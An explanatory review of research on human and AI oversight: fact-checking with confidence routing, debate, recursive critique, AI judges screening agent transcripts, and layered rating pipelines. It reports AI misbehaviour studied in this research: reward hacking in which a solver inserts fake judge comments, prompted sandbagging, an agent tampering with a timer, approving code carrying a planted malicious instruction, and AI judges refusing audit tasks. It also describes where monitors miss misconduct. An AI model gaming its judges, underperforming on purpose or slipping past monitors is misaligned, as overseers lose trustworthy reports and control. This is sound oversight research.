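In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied how to check whether individual sentences in a chatbot's answers are accurate, a task AI companies already give to human raters. In a typical example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the rater checks the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and the researchers used the majority verdict as the ground truth.

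The AI checker split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They defined its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave that verdict, so a 60–40 split gave a confidence of 0.6.

The AI was right 87.7% of the time. Non-specialists recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But the AI did much worse on sentences where its runs disagreed. The researchers sent people the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and the people's majority vote was right on 71.3%. Using the people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy from the AI's 87.7% to 89.3%.

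This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments. They found that people and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Routing by confidence picks out the cases where people are more accurate.

The gain over the AI alone was about 30 sentences out of 1,918, and the researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences, which may make the result look better than it is. Judging from the published figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were on sentences where it was confident, which nobody reviews under this scheme.

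### Why evidence helped more than a verdict

Jain and colleagues then showed different groups different parts of the AI's output and compared their accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
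| The same, plus the AI's explanation and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and was not itself published. People who saw the explanation and verdict did best when the AI was right, but did worse than chance when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's verdict when checking it yourself would have shown it was wrong. Also showing people the AI's confidence did not prevent this, even though that confidence was low for every one of these sentences. A bonus that doubled people's hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy did not prevent it either.

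Quotations can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them, and a person who sees only the quotations has to reach their own conclusion. The selection mattered, because raw search results made no significant difference. Another group saw two full AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. This group was right 64.9% of the time, no better than people without help. They also had about twice as much to read as any other group.

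In a larger round, majority votes by people who saw the evidence were 84.5% accurate on the uncertain sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. But people who had taken part before could join this round, so practice may account for some of the improvement. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing the uncertain sentences to unaided people still helped, giving 90.3%, but adding the evidence raised this only to 90.5%. Showing people the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

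### The same methods on other tasks

Routing questions to people depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions about science, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time alone and 69.3% when combined with people. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The AI's confidence did little to identify those questions, because it was about the same for right and wrong answers.

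Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used tasks closer to the oversight of AI, including spotting lies by language models and dangerous plans by AI agents. On 3,957 questions, panels of three unaided people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The two were often right on different questions, so always choosing the right source would have given 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human group. Even with the best rule for routing questions to the people or the model in each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

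Shi and colleagues also showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong by itself, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. They recognised 81.2% of the unsafe agent plans, compared with 89.7% without help. The researchers describe these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

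Such a drop matters in a review chain even though the average held steady. Unaided people's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's errors, compared with 0.60 between two models. This difference is the main reason to have a person check an AI's work, and AI assistance reduced that difference.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why results vary so much between studies. A person who combined the AI's evidence with their own perfectly would never do worse than either alone, and would do better unless the AI's evidence already included theirs. But real people may count the same evidence twice, once when they see it and again when the AI agrees with them. Whether the person and AI together beat the AI alone then depends on how capable the AI is and how much their evidence overlaps.

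Some teams do perform better than both unaided people and the AI alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked the requirements for court rulings against defendants who had not responded, with an AI recommendation for each requirement, and generally did better than either. They caught most of the wrong recommendations, and the gains from good recommendations outweighed the losses from the wrong ones they accepted.

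### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) looked for it among people who knew that an AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions came from law, medicine and Lojban (an artificial language), and each had two possible answers.

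In the first study, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the AI, when asked directly, was right on three out of four. People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all of the AI's direct answers. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both sides. This group did better on the questions the AI got wrong, though not significantly better overall.

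The person also contributed little to some of the successes. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the AI's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, GPT-3.5 itself gave the right answer during the conversation.

The second study gave people more time and better tools. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer by GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They earned $17.50 per question. Half of them also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up. Subject experts had verified the answer key.

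People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. A separate group of ten, who did their own research and saw nothing from the AI, also scored 73%. People with the list did no better than unaided people or the AI. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, but the group is too small to show much about people in general. The list may have been part of the problem, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help.

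On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. The same happened in the second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people may have taken each one they confirmed as support for the conclusion. But the study had no randomly assigned group that did the research without seeing an answer first. Some of the rise in confidence may have come from misleading sources rather than bias.

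Recchia and colleagues point out that a model's answer can sway a reviewer who hasn't seen it. Someone assessing whether a highly capable model is aligned can guess what the model would say about itself, and may expect that answer to be right because the model is right about so much else.

They also re-examined a more encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model beat both unaided people and the model. On the factual questions, people were right less often when the conversation went beyond one exchange. Participants may have answered what they already knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. That strategy works only if people know things the model does not.

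### Debate before human and AI judges

In theory, debate makes a false answer harder to defend, because a second AI system attacks it. Carro and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 507 people in total. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, each with one true statement and one false. One pair was about US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned such flights, and the false one was that it funded research and then decided they were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds. People chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

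In the main debate experiment, the share of the 92 participants who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. The initial share was below the 50% expected from guessing because many participants held a false belief about the general topic.

In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single AI system argued for an answer the researchers had assigned to it, whether true or false, and the person could ask it questions. Accuracy among the 80 people in this group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

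A score of 57.6% on a choice between two answers gives very little assurance, since anyone who acted on such verdicts would be wrong more than two times in five. The score means 53 of the 92 people were right, and with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. If judges this accurate made fully independent errors, a majority vote would need about 115 of them to be right 95% of the time. Judges who read the same debate are unlikely to be that independent.

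The highest accuracy for people, 65.3%, came from weighted voting. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, for the analysis only, and gave more weight to the votes of more confident members. A simple majority vote in the same groups gave 62.5%. When people actually discussed a debate with each other, their accuracy did not improve: it was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

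None of these procedures came close to the accuracy of asking an AI directly. Five commercial models picked the true statement between 85% and 93% of the time without reading any debate, probably because the facts were in their training data, so they had little room to improve. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and made no significant difference to the other four. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% when it read them.

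Because the study tested whether debate can change prior beliefs, the researchers also instructed the commercial models to hold a particular belief about each topic, which was false in half of the cases. The models then started close to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about ten points from debate and GPT-4o seven, while the other three hardly changed. No AI judge matched the 16-point gain among people. The comparison is loose, though, because a model instructed to believe something false is in a different position from a person who is mistaken.

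### Critiques of critiques

A person who cannot judge an answer, even after a debate about it, might still be able to judge someone else's review of it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposed that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the answer directly, and that each further level of critique is easier still.

Suppose a car travels 60 kilometres at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h, and the question is its average speed. One answer is 45 km/h, the average of the two speeds. Another is 40 km/h, because the car covers 120 kilometres in three hours. One critic prefers 45 and argues that averaging the speeds is fair because the distances are equal. A second critic prefers 40 and argues that the car spends twice as long at the lower speed. Someone who criticises these critiques can concentrate on the single question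 of whether distance or time should determine the average.

Each critic read two pieces of work from the level below, along with everything under them, and then chose an answer to the original question. Thirty-two graduates worked through questions from Chinese school, university and civil-service exams, which had official answers. In some tests, people wrote the whole chain. In others, a smaller or larger version of the language model Qwen 2.5 wrote everything except the last level. In a third kind of test, models checked their own chains. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each level.

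| Who judged whose work | Subject | First answer | Critique | Critique of critique | Third-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, people's work | English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| People, people's work | Maths | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| People, smaller Qwen's work | English | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| People, larger Qwen's work | English | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| People, smaller Qwen's work | Maths | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
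| People, larger Qwen's work | Maths | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| Qwen 14B, its own work | Hard maths | 31.7 | 34.6 | 35.2 | 35.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, its own work | Hard maths | 22.8 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, its own work | Common misconceptions | 24.7 | 40.0 | 34.7 | 37.3 |

When people judged people's work, accuracy rose at every level. Three further exams, with two levels of critique, showed the same pattern. People also grew more confident, and in most exams they finished faster. These results don't show that the task became easier, because someone who criticises critiques has already read four earlier attempts at the question. A fairer test compares the highest level with a simple vote among lower-level answers or critiques that takes about the same total effort. The highest level beat the best such vote by zero to four percentage points, or at most three questions in a test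 of 64.

The evidence for the claim is weaker when an AI writes the chain. In three of the four tests, people were less accurate at the third level than at the second. These differences also amount to only a few questions, so they do not prove that the third level is harder, but they give no support to the claim that each level is easier than the last.

People who judged AI-written chains beat people working alone. In ten of twelve comparisons, they also beat the AI's verdicts one level below, by up to 8.6 points. However, Wen and colleagues had removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. On the questions it always got wrong, every answer passed up the chain would have been wrong, and a reviewer would have had to notice this without a correct answer for comparison.

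Models struggle to judge their own work. When both pieces of work from the level below were wrong, Qwen 14B found the right answer less than 2% of the time at every level. When one was right and one wrong, it chose correctly between 52% and 56% of the time. Across all questions, critiques mostly failed to improve on the models' first answers. The hard questions in the table show gains, but mainly from the first critique. These gains may be partly an artefact, because the researchers chose questions on which the model's first answers had scored badly, and some of those low scores would have been due to chance.

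### Where the answer keys come from

The answer keys for most of these experiments came from official exam answers, subject experts or trained fact-checkers. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from reliable sources such as NASA but did not have experts verify them. Mistakes in a key limit what an experiment can measure. If 5% of the labels in the fact-checking study were wrong, a perfect checker would score only 95%. On the mislabeled sentences, an AI that made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels would score higher than a person who answered correctly.

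The usual way to study oversight of superhuman AI is to give non-experts a task that experts can already do. The non-experts stand in for future reviewers, and the experts supply the correct answers. This assumes that help that works on such tasks would also work on tasks beyond the experts' ability. Recchia and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Several people in their first study spotted wrong answers by questioning GPT-3.5 until it contradicted itself. That method would fail against a model that is consistently wrong, or one that is good at keeping a false account consistent.

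The need for an answer key also limits which tasks researchers study. Shi and colleagues accepted only question sets in which at least 90% of the reference labels were correct, and they rejected some candidates because their labels came from unvalidated AI judges. Jain and colleagues expect answer keys to become scarcer as AI approaches the level of the experts who write them, and they suggest that moral reasoning may already lack reliable ones. No panel of experts can establish whether a newly trained model has hidden goals, so nobody can measure whether an AI assistant has made a reviewer's verdict on that question more accurate or only more confident.

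## Experiments in which AI checks AI and people read the flags

In the experiments where AI assisted people, a person gave a verdict on every case they saw. Companies that run AI agents have far too many transcripts (logs of what an agent wrote and did) for people to review them all. An AI judge can instead read every transcript while people read only the ones it flags. People can correct the judge's false alarms, but they never see the misconduct it misses.

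*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a chain of this kind. Claude Fable expanded a short description of each type of misconduct into a detailed rubric, which the researchers edited by hand. They ran the rubrics on 100 randomly chosen runs, spot-checked cases flagged as severe and rewrote the rubrics accordingly. They also compared the results with a small set of transcripts that people had labelled, which was the only check in the chain that could reveal missed misconduct. Finally, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the severe cases a sceptical second reading.

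### How much known misconduct AI judges find

Researchers can count what an AI monitor misses by using METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains 10,919 labelled transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. The dataset focuses on reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts. They confirmed that 1,014 were harmless and that 1,676 showed some behaviour of interest. METR presumes that the other 8,229 are harmless but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. It scored its judges only on the reviewed transcripts.

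The 103 examples of reward hacking arose naturally. METR found them through odd scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, then confirmed each one by hand. The test omits any hacks these methods missed, which may be the hardest to spot. METR found no severe natural examples of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. The model's reasoning often mentioned the instruction, so another Claude model removed those mentions. METR checked a hundred runs and found no faulty edits. In the edited transcripts, the model may state outright that it wants to sabotage the task, and METR warns that real sandbagging could be much subtler.

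An incident investigation in which METR had relied on AI analysts prompted Hall and Thompson (2026) to rerun METR's experiment on AI judges. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* reports their results for two of the original judges and three newer models. They compared the judges at a false-positive rate of 5% (one harmless transcript flagged in 20), which METR had used because its staff could handle roughly that many false alarms during an evaluation. The best judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, compared with 87% and 78% for METR's best judges a year earlier.

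Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A company that uses AI judges has to treat each refusal as an unread transcript. If its software records a refusal as "no flag", any misconduct in that transcript will be missed too.

Judges can also miss obvious cases. In METR's test, an agent tampered with the clock that timed its program. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 out of 10, and its explanation stated that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

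Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges they tested are not good enough where people must catch nearly every case of misconduct, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is.

### What the flags cost

Suppose 1% of a million transcripts contain misconduct, and an AI judge catches 80% of them with a 5% false-positive rate. Of the 10,000 transcripts with misconduct, the judge flags 8,000 and misses 2,000. It also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones. Reviewers therefore receive 57,500 flagged transcripts, of which only about 14% contain misconduct.

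The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes agent transcripts that often run to the equivalent of dozens of pages. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each transcript, reading a million of them would take about 278 people a year. If an AI judge reads them first and raises 57,500 flags, checking the flags at half an hour each would take 28,750 hours, or a year's work for 16 people.

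The table shows what happens if misconduct becomes rarer and the judge stays the same.

| Transcripts with misconduct | Real flags | False flags | Misses | Reviewer hours per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 2,000 | 3.6 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 49,950 | 200 | 32 |
| 0.01% | 80 | 49,995 | 20 | 313 |

The total workload hardly falls, because most of it comes from harmless transcripts. In the last row, reviewers find one real case in about 626 flags. People searching for something that rare tend to overlook it, as the visual search experiments showed, so reviewers would probably dismiss some real flags.

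Finding the bad transcripts that the judge missed takes far longer. In the 1% case, the judge did not flag 942,500 transcripts, and 2,000 of those are bad. A reviewer who read unflagged transcripts at random would find one miss for every 471 read, which would take about 236 hours.

Estimating how common misconduct is takes much less work. Reviewers can read a few hundred randomly chosen flags, find that about 14% are real, and infer that the 57,500 flags include about 8,000 real cases. Dividing by the judge's 80% detection rate gives a total of about 10,000 cases. But that rate comes from test examples. If the judge catches only 40% of misconduct in real use, the total would be about 20,000.

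A second AI judge could reduce the human workload by checking only the transcripts the first judge flags. If it has the same error rates as the first judge and makes its mistakes independently, it passes on 6,400 real flags and 2,475 false ones. Reviewers can read these in about 4,400 hours, compared with 28,750 hours for all of the first judge's flags, but total misses rise from 2,000 to 3,600. The saving is much smaller if the second judge tends to wrongly flag the same harmless transcripts as the first.

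### How far AI judges' errors overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap in nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common verdict served as the correct answer. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

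n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. A majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the vote scored lower than the best judge (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%).

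Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and a narrow majority is an unreliable answer key. But the judges' errors overlapped about as much when they had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. A stronger argument for panels is that nobody can identify the best judge without an answer key. An organisation without one might pick the worst of the nine judges, a risk that a panel avoids.

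Sometimes a panel does beat all its members. *SynthAVE*, a 2026 project on labelling data for online shopping, combined 21 versions of AI judges. By Kohli's formula they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, yet *SynthAVE* reports that the panel outperformed all 21. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Adding a model from a new family therefore helped more than giving an existing model a new prompt.

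*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found almost no benefit from using a panel of small models as judges. The judges were given the correct answer and had to decide whether a solution was right. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, and the best single judge scored 89.55%. When three judges criticised each other's verdicts and could revise their own, accuracy fell in every arrangement tested. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a confident wrong verdict can displace a correct one.

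Judges also tend to give higher marks to models that make the same mistakes as they do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes on multiple-choice questions overlapped beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Nine judges then marked free-text answers to the same questions without an answer key. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the analysis accounted for those models' accuracy.

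Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. The comparison used multiple-choice questions and does not establish a cause. If the pattern also holds for judging transcripts, two capable judges from different developers may be less independent than two weaker ones.

### Judges grading their own work

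*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of AI judges' apparent preference for their own answers to uncertainty. A model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, so it will sometimes pick its own bad answer by chance.

To separate real bias from uncertainty, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35% chance of being better, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across repeats of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. A real bias remained in some models. On one set of general requests, Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 percentage points.

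Labels can bias AI judges even when authorship does not. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models made selections in a task with no correct answers and judges scored them. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. Judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, whoever had really made it.

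Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that such a label by itself made little difference to how models rated code and agents' actions. Where the work appeared in the conversation mattered much more. Models rated code as safer and more correct when they had just written it in the same conversation than when a user submitted the identical code in a new one. The bias was greatest for faulty code. A model rated a working program above a faulty one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when it wrote and rated a program in the same reply. In one test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code in which it had followed a planted malicious instruction. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

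A judge that reads finished transcripts in a new conversation avoids the worst of this problem, but a coding agent that reviews its own change before submitting it does not. Testing that agent on stored examples of other models' code would overstate how well it checks its own code. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model can fairly audit other models from the same company.

### When the judge's verdicts train the model

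An AI judge's mistakes do more damage when its verdicts are the reward in training, because the model being trained can learn to exploit them, which is called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using maths problems whose answers they knew but kept out of the training. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions, and the weaker Flash Lite judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour.

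When the solver had to satisfy only the judge, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The solver had started to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. The judge's own assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, rewarded by the share of verdicts against the solver. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge remained about as reliable as before. Rewarding the solver for truly correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more useful than the two extra points. Without an answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so does not know when to stop training.

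Kenton and colleagues got debate to work only after they restricted the critic. In early runs, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured long text. They think debate training will probably teach players to hack the judge by default unless developers limit them. Their limits of up to 150 words per critique kept training stable but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They could confirm that the limits worked because they had the correct answers. For a task without an answer key, a developer would have to assume that a limit tested on maths also works there.

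Another experiment used a deliberately weakened judge. Allowing the solver to reply to the critique kept the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate, but the arguments were poor. The critic often invented quotations, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations. In a separate experiment, the critic improved only slowly even when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

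### Critics and cooperating advisers

Even without any training, a critic can also help a judge, but not reliably. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some AI judges and not others. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated why, using programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer.

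The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, reducing the share of wrong answers that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge also checked the work much less often when it had a critique, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself instead of a claim to test. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest finding out, before using a critic, whether it outperforms the judge and whether the judge will check its claims. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

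A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Replies did help the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' work, but those replies were part of training, which Elasky and colleagues did not study.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the advisers to cooperate instead of compete. Two strong models that disagreed about an expert-level question looked for the step at which their arguments diverged. In each of up to five rounds, each model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then read the exchange and gave the final answer. The researchers used 620 questions on which exactly one adviser started with the right answer.

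| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without advice | 19.6% |
| Debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two separate explanations, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 62.1% |
| The better adviser alone | 64.6% |

Choosing at random between the two advisers would have scored 50%, so debate did not help the judge choose between them. Cooperation did better, but not as well as accepting the better adviser's first answer, which requires knowing which adviser is better. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate than with cooperation.

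The judge added almost nothing to the cooperative version. The two advisers reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions in each set. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so in practice the checking stopped with the advisers. Some of those answers were wrong, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. The method also assumes that both advisers are honest, since two dishonest ones could get a false answer past this judge by agreeing on it.

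## Layered review in everyday rating and code work

Companies that rate AI outputs or change software every day have no known correct answers to check most of that work against, so they rely on written instructions, spot checks and second opinions. Some teams publish these procedures in enough detail for readers to estimate what errors they miss.

### The layers of a rating pipeline

A rating project starts with a guideline that tells raters what to judge and what to ignore. Raters practise on test items or have to pass them before they start. Managers may then plant questions whose answers they know, have a second person rate the same items, and ask a third to settle disagreements. An inspector may also reread part of each batch and send bad batches back.

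*MultiWorldBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used several of these layers to compare AI systems that generate video of a two-player Minecraft game. Raters watched two videos and chose the better one on a single criterion, such as whether a block placed by one player is still there when the other returns. Each rater first did 30 practice comparisons and went over any wrong or ambiguous answers with the researchers. Three raters then judged each of 300 pairs independently. Inspectors rechecked 20% of every batch, and if more than 10% of that sample was wrong, a different rater redid the whole batch.

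Adjudicating disagreements between reviewers is expensive. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how research papers on language technology describe their raters. For 41 papers, at least two people read each one independently and discussed their differences, and a third person settled any that remained. The resulting reference entries took about €6,300 of staff time. Gemini 3.1 Pro then processed almost 2,000 other papers for €8,300. It matched 79.9% of the adjudicated entries, while two people working separately had agreed on 79.2%.

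### What an inspection lets through

Suppose a batch of 1,000 labels contains 80 errors. An inspector who rereads 200 of the labels finds 16 errors on average. That 8% error rate is below the 10% limit, so the batch passes. Even if the inspector corrects all 16, about 64 errors remain among the 800 labels that nobody rechecked.

The sample can also, by chance, have a higher or lower error rate than the whole batch. The table shows how often batches of different quality would pass, assuming the inspector recognises every error.

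| Wrong labels in the batch | Chance that it passes | Errors among the 800 unchecked labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99% | 40 |
| 8% | 90% | 64 |
| 10% | 56% | 80 |
| 12% | 20% | 96 |
| 15% | 2% | 120 |

An inspection like this is good at finding a rater who has misunderstood the task, which is partly why Xu and colleagues wanted it. It does little about occasional mistakes. Having three raters per item helps more with those. If each rater is wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 1.8% of the time.

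Small samples are even less useful for measuring how well a checker finds rare faults. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of 1,000 items that include 20 defects. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Testers can deliberately include more defects, but they then have to reweight the results to estimate performance on ordinary work.

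Planted questions have a similar problem. Suppose raters get ten a day and have to answer at least nine correctly. A rater who is wrong 20% of the time would still pass on 38% of days, and one who is wrong only 5% of the time would fail on about 9%. A manager needs weeks of results to tell the two apart. The questions also need undisputed answers, so they tend to be easier than the cases on which raters most need checking.

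### When the guideline is wrong

Suppose the guideline for rating ibuprofen answers requires raters to check the dose and ignore interactions with other medicines. The people who write the qualifying test and the planted questions take the correct answers from the guideline. A rater who marks an answer down for omitting an interaction that can harm the kidneys loses points on the test. If she gets the job anyway, the second reviewer disagrees with her, the adjudicator overrules her and the inspector records her label as an error. The remaining raters mostly agree with one another, and the company trains its model on answers that omit the risk.

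*MultiWorldBench* had inspectors check whether each choice followed the instructions and whether the video supported it. Neither check would reveal a bad instruction. If raters interpret a sound guideline differently, their disagreements can expose the problem. To find a mistake in the guideline itself, someone has to compare it with outside evidence, such as medical research or user complaints.

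Outsiders often can't do this because they never see the guideline. Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked at 2,667 rating tasks and found that papers gave the number of items rated for 86.0% of them, but released the guideline for only 34.1%. Papers mentioned training the raters for 18.7%, though some teams may have trained them without saying so. Papers that used raters to evaluate a model gave less detail than papers that used them to build a dataset, even though the evaluations often supported the paper's main claim.

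### Seven seconds per item

*DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster pipeline at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. An AI editor changed pictures to match particular answers. For example, it might enlarge a red block until "large" became the right answer to a question about its size. An AI verifier screened the edited pictures. Twelve people from data-labelling companies then judged whether each picture supported its answer, one person per picture, and discarded any they were unsure about. In a second round, reviewers compared all the pictures made for the same question. If someone's work failed this check, a different person redid it.

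Each person reviewed 500 items per hour, or about one every seven seconds. The labelling companies charged 0.0568 yuan per item, or about 28 yuan (roughly $4) for an hour's work, and the workers' wages have to come out of that. Seven seconds may be enough to see whether a jacket is red, but the finished dataset also includes 3,863 questions about charts, which may take longer to check. Payment per item gives the labelling company a reason to hurry, and the threat of having work returned counteracts this only if the next reviewer notices the mistakes.

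Other projects allow much more time. For *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), 35 people recruited online checked an AI's assessments of legal evidence. They earned $16 an hour, took an average of 11.2 minutes per task and adjusted the assessments for 229 of 435 pieces of evidence. This work can't be done in seven seconds, and it is too different from judging pictures to show what the extra time or pay achieved.

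The records at Alibaba also show how a later layer of review can obscure an earlier one. In one automated check, the AI verifier answered the question from the edited picture without seeing the intended answer. The researchers later filled in some of the results of this check or inferred them from a person's approval of the picture. As they acknowledge, these records cannot be used to measure how often pictures passed the AI check, or therefore how well it worked.

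### Raters who use AI, and AI that checks raters

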